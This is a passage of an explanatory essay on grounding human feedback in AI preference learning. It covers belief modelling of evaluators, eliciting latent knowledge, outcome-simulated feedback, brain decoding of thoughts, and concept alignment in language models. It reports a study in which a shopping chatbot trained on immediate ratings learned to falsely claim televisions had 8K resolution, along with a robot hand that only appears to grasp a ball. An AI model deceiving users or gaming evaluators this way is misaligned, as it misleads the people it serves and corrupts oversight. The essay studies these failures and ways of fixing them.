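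Let ξ be everything the AI did, and o what the evaluator saw. The evaluator's *ontology* λ gives the true strength of each feature in ξ. Their *feature belief* ε gives the strength they think each feature has after seeing o. They also attach a weight R to each feature, according to how much they like it. The true value of the AI's behaviour is then

G(ξ) = the sum over all features of λ(ξ) × R,

while the evaluator's rating is

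G(o) = the sum over all features of ε(o) × R.

The weights are the same in both formulas, so the evaluator can be wrong about what happened but not about how much they care. If the learner knows ε, it can work out the weights from the ratings and apply them to what really happened. The evaluator may be unable to judge the true strengths. For example, someone may want a mathematical proof to be correct without being able to check it.

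Adding up features is a strong simplification. A diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup has no fixed weight for white wine, so the model would need a separate feature for each combination of soup and wine. Lang and Forré leave theories without this restriction to future work.

### Working out the weights

Suppose an evaluator cares about two features, whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it knocks over a cup. They rate three videos:

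| What the evaluator believes happened | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The hand grasped the ball | (1, 0) | 5 |
| The hand knocked over a cup | (0, 1) | −1 |
| The hand did both | (1, 1) | 4 |

Let a be the weight of grasping and b the weight of knocking over a cup. The first rating gives a = 5 and the second gives b = −1. The third gives a + b = 4, which agrees with the other two. If the third rating had been 7, no weights would have fit all three ratings, and the designers would have known that something in the belief model was wrong.

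Now suppose the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball. The true features are (0, 0), so the learner gives the behaviour a value of 0, even though the evaluator rated it 5. A learner without the belief model would try to attribute the 5 to something in the video, such as a hand between the camera and the ball.

The result depends on which videos the evaluator sees. If they see one grasp and then two, with believed features (1, 0) and (2, 0) and ratings of 5 and 10, both ratings give a = 5. The second feature is 0 both times, so b could be −1 or 100, and a learner that guessed 100 would train a robot to knock over cups.

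Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. To find it, take every change to the weights that leaves all the ratings the same, and calculate how each would alter the value of things the AI could do. With only the grasping videos, any change to b leaves the ratings the same but alters the value of every action that knocks over a cup. If there were no cups in the room, the change would make no difference and there would be no ambiguity. In symbols, the ambiguity is

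Λ(ker(E) ∩ V),

where E turns weights into ratings, ker(E) is the set of weight changes that E turns into zero, V is the set of weights the designers consider possible, and Λ turns weights into true values. A belief model is *complete* if the ambiguity is zero. This is guaranteed if the true features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of features that the evaluator believed they saw.

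Prior knowledge can reduce the number of ratings needed. Lang and Forré give the example of learning which stories a child called Alice likes, assuming that children care only about rule-breaking, scariness, moral lessons and non-linear storytelling. Her ratings of four suitably varied stories are enough to find the weight she gives each feature. If the designers also know that a child's weight for scariness is always the opposite of their weight for moral lessons, three ratings can be enough.

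### Mistakes the evaluator always makes

In another of their examples, a programmer rates pieces of code without noticing that one contains a security vulnerability. The ratings are compatible with the programmer liking vulnerabilities, disliking them or not caring about them. Like the person who ranked worlds without hearing about the genocide, the programmer had no chance to react to the vulnerability.

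The learner can solve this problem if the programmer also rates one piece of code with a vulnerability they do notice. From that rating, it can infer how much the programmer dislikes vulnerabilities, and then mark down the code in which they missed one. So the evaluator doesn't have to understand everything they see, as long as they recognise each kind of problem at least once.

The learner also has to know which vulnerabilities the programmer missed, and it can't work that out from the ratings alone. A rating of 5 could come from someone who is sure they saw a grasp and values it at 5, or from someone who is half sure and values it at 10. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits, but to use it the designers would already have to know how good every action is. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to find out what the evaluator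 believed than what they value. That seems true of the robot hand, because anyone who looks from the side can see how the video misled people. It is less clear when the evaluator is judging a long report on an unfamiliar subject.

### Covering the true model

Nobody can list the exact features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model would work as well. One model *covers* another if, for any weights in the second, some weights in the first give the same ratings and the same true values. A model that covers the evaluator's can represent whatever the evaluator wants. It may also represent many things they don't want, so its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the evaluator's model. But if it is complete, the learner can use it to find the true values without knowing the evaluator's features.

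The example is a two-by-two grid. A robot hand and a button each occupy one square, and they can share it, which makes 16 arrangements. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button, which requires both to be on the same square. They don't care about the scene's orientation, so they distinguish only three arrangements: same square, neighbouring squares and diagonal squares. They watch from below, so they can't tell the top row from the bottom row.

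A learner that lists all 16 arrangements covers the evaluator's model, because it can give every rotated or reflected copy the same weight. But the learner could also add 1 to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two arrangements apart and considers them equally likely, so the changes cancel out in every rating. This ambiguity disappears if the designers specify that mirror images and rotations have the same value.

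A machine's model is certain to cover the evaluator's model if a single set of weighted sums can translate its features into the evaluator's, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes. No such translation exists if the machine has no counterpart to one of the evaluator's concepts, which is the case the pointers problem concerns.

### Using a language model's activations

Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply the features. When the model processes text or video, each of its internal units takes a value, called an activation. Other researchers have found that weighted sums of activations often correspond to concepts people recognise. A capable model might therefore contain everything needed to express an evaluator's features, even if nobody writes them down.

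The designers would first give the evaluator's observations to a version of the model that can interpret them only as well as the evaluator can. They would then find a weight for each of its activations so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's ratings. Finally, they would give the full record of the AI's behaviour to the capable model and apply the same weights to its activations. In ordinary training, by contrast, the system that predicts ratings may receive the full record, so it can learn to associate high ratings with behaviour the evaluator never saw.

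The hardest part is making a version of the model that shares the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest three methods:

- If the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, the designers can show the same model only what the evaluator saw.
- They can ask the model to think like a typical human evaluator.
- They can use a copy from earlier in training, when the model was less capable.

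The first method would work for the robot hand if the model got no more clues from the video than a person did. The second may change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally. Lang and Forré cite evidence that activations can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. The third assumes that a weaker model makes the same mistakes as a person, but the model's mistakes might be quite different.

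Completeness can also require many ratings. If the activations can vary in 4,000 independent ways, the designers need at least 4,000 suitably varied ratings to determine all the weights, unless they can rule out some possibilities in advance. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people think it is safe. The designers want to train a "reporter" that uses what the AI knows to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

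The difficulty is that two very different reporters could do equally well in training. One translates the AI's knowledge into the person's terms, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera. As long as people judge the training examples correctly, both give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people. For the robot hand, the first would report that the ball is still on the table, and the second would report that the hand is holding it.

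Researchers who want to elicit latent knowledge regard the second reporter as a failure. Belief modelling needs something like both reporters, because it corrects feedback by comparing what happened with what the person thought happened. Neither has to answer questions in words, though, as long as a suitable translation of the activations exists.

A reliable reporter of the first kind would reduce the need to model mistaken beliefs, because the designers could tell evaluators that the hand isn't touching the ball and ask them to rate the video again. A belief model would still help with feedback that people had already given, or with facts too complicated to explain to them. A good simulation of the evaluator might also help identify the wrong kind of reporter, since a truthful reporter's answers should differ from the simulation's whenever the evidence is misleading.

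### Beliefs about what happens next

People who evaluate short clips also have beliefs about what will happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. In clip A it moves to the left edge and loses 1 point, and in clip B it makes a longer move and loses 2. Under the usual model, people compare the total reward within each clip, so everyone should prefer A. But someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, will prefer A.

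Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around but the evaluator thinks it does. A learner that assumes the evaluator knows the grid will conclude from their choice of A that they value something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

(the sum of the rewards in the clip) + V(final state),

where V is the evaluator's own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come. The learner infers both the rewards and V from the evaluator's choices. This is possible because two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a preference between them must come from the rewards within the clips. Similarly, if a chess player prefers clips in which their side captures the queen, the learner can treat the capture as a sign of future success and learn that the player only wants to win.

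Marklund and Van Roy prove that the inferred rewards express the person's real goals if a reward function can represent those goals and the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of how the future unfolds. Their method, unlike Lang and Forré's, doesn't require the designers to know the person's beliefs in advance. But it assumes that the person sees correctly what is in the clip, so it wouldn't help with the robot hand.

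*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people's beliefs about how skilled the AI is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An evaluator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but if the trained car is a mediocre driver, following that preference could destroy it. An evaluator who prefers the inland road may dislike cliffs or may only doubt the car's driving ability, and a learner has to distinguish these reasons before it can apply the preference to a better car.

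Their human study found that telling people different things about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, training usually worked best when evaluators had a roughly accurate idea of what the agent would be able to do afterwards, and the results were often worse when evaluators assumed it would be perfect.

### Showing people the outcome first

Designers can also try to correct evaluators' beliefs before asking for feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who chose among three products and depended on the chatbot for information about them. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid.

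When evaluators rated the conversation straight away, training raised the ratings but made the real outcomes worse, until the average outcome score was negative. One chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When evaluators first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, ratings and outcomes improved together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K.

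A language model played both shopper and evaluator during the main training, so this is mostly evidence about simulated people. A separate study with human users also favoured the second chatbot. The approach doesn't require working out what evaluators believed. It works best when the outcome is easy to simulate and understand, as with a television that lacks a feature. It would help less if evaluators couldn't recognise a bad outcome when they saw one.

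### Teaching people what to judge by

An evaluator who sees everything correctly may still not judge by the criterion the learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can be led to use a particular criterion. Participants learned the rules of a computer game in which a van loses a point for most moves, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. The two criteria were the score so far, meaning the sum of the rewards within the route, and the best final score the van could still get, which is equivalent to measuring how far the route departed from optimal play.

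These can conflict. Going two steps away from the destination and collecting a coin gives a score so far of −1. Going two steps towards it scores −2, but can lead to a higher final score because the van doesn't have to turn back.

The researchers tried showing participants the relevant score, training them to calculate it, and changing only the question. They also trained people on the van game and then had them judge routes in a spaceship game. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each criterion, first in a control group and then in a group that the researchers had steered towards that criterion.

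| Method | People per group | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the score had a clear effect, and so did training them. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards judging by the score so far, but asking which path reflected better decision-making hardly changed their answers. People in the control groups already tended to judge by the best final score, which left less room for change. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one new question significantly shifted people towards a criterion the researchers had not intended.

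Most of these groups were very small, and the statistical tests treated each choice as a separate data point, although every participant made dozens. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention: 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first experiment on the question. The results show that training can work on attentive people in a simple game, but give little idea of how large the effect would be among ordinary evaluators.

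The algorithm also didn't always learn better when people followed the criterion it assumed. When the researchers trained people to use the best final score, the algorithm more often learned rewards that led to nearly optimal play. Training them to use the score so far led to comparatively poor results, even though their answers matched the algorithm's assumption much more closely.

### Grounding a preference or changing it

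Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this, because the researchers told participants what every event in the game was worth. But they also asked participants how often they agreed with the criterion they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Agreement averaged 6.3 for the best final score and 4.2 for the score so far. People who used the score so far gave answers with a clear meaning, but left to themselves they would have answered many of the questions differently.

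This method therefore grounds feedback by having the evaluator and the learner agree on what "better" means. If both know it means "higher score so far", they will understand each other, whether or not the evaluator cares about the score so far. The method can reveal preferences only if designers can infer what the person wants from the agreed criterion. In the game they could, at least in principle, because both criteria are calculated from the same rewards, but someone comparing two chatbot answers has no such list of rewards.

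Evaluators can also choose a criterion that nobody gave them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they thought an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. These answers were about how the AI should behave in future, so a learner that treated them as reactions to the example people were shown would misinterpret them.

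A learner can use such differences by asking several questions and recording which one each answer belongs to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a person can think that winning the lottery is better than losing and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. These judgments would seem contradictory if the learner treated them as answers to the same question. By keeping them apart, it could infer that the person likes money and dislikes poor odds.

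## Can the contents of thoughts be read from brains or from language models?

A learner cannot tell whether someone is judging the lottery win or the decision to buy a ticket without knowing what that person is thinking about. Most proposals for grounding thoughts assume this knowledge is available. Armstrong's criterion needs an internal variable to compare with the world, his research agenda needs the mental models in which people make comparisons, and Lang and Forré's method needs the evaluator's beliefs. It is an empirical question whether anyone can find these in a real brain, or good substitutes for them in a language model.

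### Two programs for Alice

Armstrong wrote two posts explaining why looking inside should help. They concern Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want to please him by losing. Normally we could find out which by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or by hearing what she tells her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this works only because we assume, without noticing, that she is a fairly ordinary human. That assumption rules out a possible agent that wants nothing but Bob's love and still behaves, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants nothing but money.

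The earlier of the two posts, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, writes her decision as a short program. It calculates

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

where h₁ estimates her chance of winning from the cards, h₂ estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and a sets how much each one counts. Suppose the cards give h₁ = 0.95, while Bob's confident manner gives h₂ = 0.1. A program that looks only at the cards and calls when P is above 0.5 will call. So will a program that looks only at Bob and calls when P is below 0.5. They make the same move for opposite reasons, which is how Armstrong gets around his own impossibility result.

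This reading still assumes that h₂ estimates Alice's chances of winning, but the code shows only that h₂ changes with how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, the same number could mean the opposite, and a program that seemed to be folding to avoid a loss would be folding in order to lose. Armstrong suggests that h₂ probably does estimate her chances if it moves in the right direction each time Bob reveals his hand, or if it also rises when Alice's own cards are better.

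He then makes the example harder. In the word game Codenames, Bob wants Alice to pick "Dolphin" from four words and gives the clue "aquatic". Alice's program uses its map of Bob's associations to pick "New York", which is on the coast. The map also gets less accurate every time the program updates it. This evidence alone might suggest that Alice is deliberately losing. But if the map belongs to a larger module that becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, and that module otherwise works well, it seems fair to say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing. So an inaccurate component can still be about Bob because of what it is connected to, and testing only its predictions would miss this.

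Real brains don't have labelled modules. A commenter on the later post predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not identify people's models and judgements this way, now or within ten years. Armstrong admitted that his remarks about neuroscience were mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The commenter also pointed out that someone who thinks about a friend is running a small model of that friend, including the friend's likes and dislikes, and that a scanner would have to distinguish those preferences from the thinker's own.

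Some evidence suggests that this is a practical worry. In *Neural representations in mPFC and insula encode individual differences*, people judged items for themselves and on another person's behalf. Those who guessed the other person's preferences more accurately had more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, when judging for the other person than for themselves. This difference indicates who is good at guessing, but not what anyone prefers or which of two preferences in the same head is the person's own.

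### What a trained agent knows about a person

AI agents may be an easier place to look for human preferences. An agent that has to live with people should learn something about what they want, whatever its own goal is, and engineers can inspect every number inside it. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this in a small grid world. The agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. A second button turns on an electric fence that scares the human away, but the fence reduces the agent's reward at every step, so the agent does best by waiting to turn it on until the human is about to get angry.

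After training the agent, Wichers trained a separate predictor on only 50 labelled examples to tell whether the human was content, meaning neither angry nor scared off by the fence. One version took the agent's internal activations as input, and another took the picture of the grid that the agent receives. The table gives the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen content moment above a randomly chosen discontented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

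| Input to the predictor | Agent loses reward when the human takes apples | Agent loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The single best activation | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The picture | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The second column is the control, in which the human's anger carried no penalty for the agent. In this condition, the agent's activations were hardly more informative about the human's mood than the picture was. Agents in the first column therefore seem to have learned about the human's mood because anger carried a penalty, and much of that information was in one unit.

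A team that included Wichers had less success extending the result. It tried several ways of reusing the agent's network, and on a similar grid the best scored 0.91, compared with 0.89 for a predictor that used only pictures. In an environment based on the video game Doom, the predictor had to tell whether a monster, standing in for the human, was attacking the agent or a marine. Both methods scored 0.82, and the team dropped the project. One reader suggested that the method could help only with preferences of moderate difficulty. It is easy to see from a picture that there are too many apples, while an agent would probably be as unable as its designers' predictor to judge how sublime a haiku is.

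Even the successful version has narrow implications, because the human was simulated with a few lines of code and had only one grievance, and the designers supplied the label "content". The control also suggests that an agent learns about people's wishes only to the extent that those people can affect its reward. Its network would presumably encode little about the wishes of someone who minded losing the apples but couldn't do anything about it.

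### Turning brain activity into words

NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes how Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues in Texas used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, to record three people's brain activity while they listened to 16 hours of stories. The team built a decoder for each listener that matched this activity to the meanings of words and phrases. When a participant heard someone say they didn't have their driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. It could also identify which of five short stories a participant was silently telling.

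In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched silent scenes instead of listening to spoken language. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned those captions into lists of numbers, called semantic features. Horikawa fitted a linear model to predict these features from brain activity. To describe a new scan, the method starts from a meaningless placeholder and uses a second language model to suggest wording changes. It keeps the wordings whose features are closest to those predicted from the scan, and repeats this 100 times.

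The resulting sentence identified the video a person had watched from among 100 candidates about half the time, against 1% by chance. When people recalled a video with nothing on the screen, the best subjects reached nearly 40%. Shuffling the words of the descriptions made them less accurate, so the method was recovering something about how the parts of a scene were related, such as whether the grass was in the mug or the mug in the grass. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference to accuracy, which is encouraging for Armstrong's purposes because many of the thoughts he cares about never become words.

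However, the conditions were more favourable than they would be for reading a passing wish, which has no prompt and happens once. Written prompts told the subjects which video to recall, and the main results average five attempts to recall each video. Single attempts gave weaker but still usable descriptions.

The most accurate readings of inner speech come from electrodes inside the brain. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with paralysis who had implants in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently said sentences they had been shown, while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the computer got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong, depending on the person. Two of them tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was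 between 26% and 54%.

Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode thoughts they hadn't dictated. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite food, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish these sentences because they couldn't tell whether the output matched what anyone had been thinking. So the decoders work best when the experimenter already knows the content, which is also the only case in which their output is easy to check.

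Even if a decoder produced "I wish I was rich" from someone's inner speech without error, the transcript would not show what "rich" refers to, which is the problem Armstrong's example began with. Horikawa's approach might go further, since the person could be picturing a paid bill or a big house, and a description of the picture is some evidence about their mental model. The machine would still have to infer whether the person wants the house or just pictures wealth that way.

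### How much of the sentence comes from the brain?

Decoders increasingly rely on language models to fill gaps in the signal. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 reconstructs sentences as people type them, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, adding a language model cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%. When the signal is poor, the system produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the one typed. When one participant typed a sentence about cars not being allowed somewhere, the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Most of the useful signal came from the brain area that moves the fingers, so the system is closer to reading someone's typing than their thoughts.

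*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and Shamma, 2026) compared decoding words that people heard with decoding words they imagined. Decoding imagined words worked best with more weight on the language model and less on the brain signal, because that signal was weaker.

Relying on a language model to help decode thoughts is sensible for a patient who wants to ask for a glass of water, but less suitable for preference learning. The language model fills gaps with what people usually say, so the decoder will tend to turn an unusual wish into a common one. If most people who start a thought with "I wish I was" continue with "rich", a system acting on the decoded wish might give money to someone who wished they were braver.

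*MindAlign* (2026) tries to recover what a person silently says to themselves about a picture, in their own words, which is closer to Armstrong's goal. It fits a separate decoder to each of five participants. But the system receives the picture along with the scan, so any plausible sentence could come partly from the picture. A fair test would check whether the system can distinguish two people's different thoughts about the same picture.

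Horikawa acknowledges this kind of problem and calls mind captioning an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction. The choice of language model, the language of the captions and what the annotators paid attention to all affect the descriptions it produces. In effect, the method finds the words other people would use for a scene like the one in this person's head, much as Quine's linguist did with "gavagai".

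### Cooperation, and decoders built on other people

The Texas decoders needed willing participants. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and according to NIH, people could defeat a decoder trained on them by naming animals in their heads or telling themselves a different story. Kunz and colleagues built a similar protection into their system. In a test with one participant, it ignored inner speech until the participant silently said a keyword, and it did this correctly 98.75% of the time. They also trained a decoder of attempted speech to output nothing when people only imagined speaking.

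Long training sessions with each person may become unnecessary. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, tested decoders trained on other people and then transferred to a new person. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports identifying imagined words at better than chance in people whose recordings were not used in training. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, did the same for imagined movements and emotional states, and their system beat three earlier ones on all four datasets they used. A decoder can therefore work on someone other than the person who trained it, although that person can still resist by thinking about something else.

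Transferring a decoder between people works because different brains represent the same things in related ways. This limits its use for preference learning, since a transferred decoder should do well on what "dog" means to nearly everyone but badly on whatever is peculiar to one person, such as a childhood in which being rich meant having a house with stairs. Decoders fitted to one person have a better chance of capturing this, but only if the training data include that person's own descriptions. Horikawa's captions came from strangers, and he suggests that training on subjects' own reports might bring the output closer to their experience.

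Some research doesn't connect a person's brain activity to that same person's thoughts. In *Mapping patterns of thought onto brain activity during movie-watching*, 44 people had watched film clips in a scanner, and 120 different people watched the same clips and reported what kinds of thoughts they were having. Matching the scans to the reports by the moment in the film can show which brain states tend to accompany which kinds of thought, but not what any of the 44 people scanned was thinking.

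### From the topic to what someone wants

Two people might both imagine moving to a house by the sea, one with longing and the other with dread. Mind captioning would probably miss this difference in their scans, because Horikawa told the annotators to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, and the generated descriptions rarely mention impressions or feelings.

In Armstrong's terms, a caption gives at most the model M that a question evokes, while preference learning needs the judgement J as well. Guo and colleagues come closer to J, because the states they decoded include emotions. But an emotion isn't a preference. Most people would find a friend's funeral very unpleasant to imagine and would still want to be there.

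Neuroscientists have also looked for value directly, mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* scanned people with anorexia and healthy people while they chose between foods. Activity in this region rose only weakly with how much they valued the options. The estimated effect was 2.39, with a 94% interval from −0.05 to 4.83, which just includes zero. When the signal is this weak, a preference learner would do better to ask people how much they value the options.

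There may not always be a single value to find. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, lists as unresolved whether every choice requires the brain to compute one overall value. It also describes a shift in behavioural research towards the view that people construct values in context. This would fit Armstrong's approach, since he expects many separate comparisons and leaves the machine to combine them.

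Some researchers want to use these signals anyway. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models on human brain data, including simultaneous recordings from several regions involved in reward and value. The researchers hope to learn from the processes that produce people's judgements, whereas current training uses only the resulting ratings. Experimenters have already trained robots using reward and error signals recorded from the scalp, but the proposal acknowledges that little research has gone beyond this to higher-level values.

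A signal that marks a thought as good also needs grounding. If someone's brain responds positively as they imagine being rich, the response could be to the house, the security or the neighbours' envy. To separate these, an experimenter could ask the person to imagine the house with the debts still unpaid, then the debts paid but no house, and see when the response disappears. These are one-step hypotheticals asked in a scanner, and they have the usual drawback that each question may change what the person thinks. The scanner mostly adds a check on whether the person means what they say.

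### Do language models share people's concepts?

If brains are hard to read, a machine might instead rely on concepts of its own that resemble the person's. One way to look for such a resemblance is to measure *representational alignment*. Researchers measure how similar each pair of items in a set is in one system, do the same in another, and check whether the two lists of similarities agree.

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which made sense to people, and which resembled the dimensions behind human judgements. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used a language model's numerical representations of captions to predict how the brain responds to pictures. After fitting the model, the researchers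 could use a few sentences about food, such as one about a hamburger with fries, to predict the pattern of brain activity that a picture of food would produce.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) looked for brain areas that respond to a concept whether people read about it or see a picture of it, and found that language models matched these areas too. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about how the brain represents concepts, and that no region is clearly dedicated to them. A referee of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* objected that people in such studies may picture a dog when they read the word, and silently say "dog" when they see the picture. A decoder could then succeed with both without having found an abstract concept of a dog.

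A model's representations can also match the similarities between a person's thoughts without referring to the same things. Suppose a person's thoughts of being rich and being secure are very similar, and both are very different from the thought of being famous. A model could reproduce those similarities exactly even if its representation of "rich" tracked only bank balances. De Blanc's method for translating between ontologies has the same limitation.

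Language models and people agree less on the details. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models sort things into much the same broad categories as people do, but are poor at judging which members are typical, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Armstrong expects people's preferences to be strongest for central examples of a concept and weaker for borderline ones. If so, a preference learner that misjudges which examples are central will also misjudge how much the person cares about them.

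All of these studies compare models with an average over many people. Louis Martí and colleagues (2023) estimated that at least ten to thirty distinct versions of the concept exist for even common nouns, and found that people greatly overestimate how many others share theirs. If people differ this way over "penguin", they presumably also differ over "rich". A model that matched the average perfectly could be wrong about a given person's concept most of the time, and the person might not realise that they needed to explain it.

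### Do they ascribe beliefs and desires as people do?

Armstrong's optimistic scenario also requires a machine to interpret people roughly as other people do. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave standard psychological tests of this ability to several language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints and working out what someone with a false belief would do. It did worse at spotting a *faux pas*, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. Its answers to further questions suggested that it could infer that the speaker didn't know, but tended not to commit to that conclusion.

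Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) found a different gap, between identifying what a person believes and using that belief to predict what she will do. In one of their stories, a shopper picks up a tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. The leading models of the time nearly always correctly identified that she was unaware of the mould, but were much less reliable at predicting that she would pay for the crisps. Newer models may well do better, since longer reasoning tends to fix this sort of error.

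Researchers have also found signs of these ascriptions inside the models. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) could tell from a language model's activations whether a character in a story believed a claim, separately from whether the claim was true. Changing the activations changed the model's answers about the character. This is the best counterpart so far to Alice's labelled modules, and much more than anyone can do with a human brain. But the activations represent beliefs the model ascribes to a fictional character, so they help with a real person only if the model's representation of that person is accurate.

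The tests also have agreed answers. Nearly everyone thinks the shopper doesn't know about the mould, just as nearly everyone would say the person at the fridge wanted fresh ham. Passing them shows that a model has absorbed the common assumptions about what people believe and want, but not what it would do in the chocolate auction, where sensible observers could disagree about whether a higher bid reflects a taste or a bias.

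### The 2020 forecast

Armstrong expected language models to run into trouble much earlier than this. He based his forecast that they would level off near the best human ability on a comparison of two ways to predict text. One uses a full model of the physical world, including the people who write, and the other uses a much simpler model of how people write. Armstrong reasoned that as long as the simple model worked, training would not push a system towards the full one. Even if the full model were better, each small step towards it would also have to improve the system's predictions, and he thought it very unlikely that every step would.

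The forecast was wrong, since by late 2026 systems built on language models had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This may be partly because their training changed. Armstrong allowed that pressure towards a better model could come from reinforcement learning, and developers now use a great deal of it, rewarding models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. A model trained this way gets no reward for writing what a typical mathematician would write if that answer is wrong.

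Whether these systems' symbols are grounded is a separate question, and mathematical ability is poor evidence that they are. A computer can check a formal proof purely by the shape of its symbols, just as Searle handles Chinese characters in his Chinese room thought experiment. A system could therefore be far better than any human at proofs without having symbols that refer to things in the world, such as rabbits or rent. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, grounding depends on whether training favoured an internal state because it carried information about something in the world. Success at predicting the results of experiments, or at repairing a machine from a description of its faults, would be better evidence of grounding.

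Armstrong's proposed test, in which a model has to come up with relativity from papers written before 1905, is more relevant because it concerns the physical world. Current models can't take the test because their training data already includes relativity. Even if a model trained only on the old papers passed, the result would be open to interpretation, because those papers report measurements by people who had handled the instruments. The model would be drawing on their grounding, much as a reader of the Linear A encyclopaedia would. Armstrong would count that as understanding physics, but Harnad probably would not.

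A more modest test for preference learning would be to give a model a person's letters and ask which of two readings of a wish that person would accept. The test would use cases where most people would accept the other reading, so a model that had learned only the average meaning of a word like "rich" would fail.
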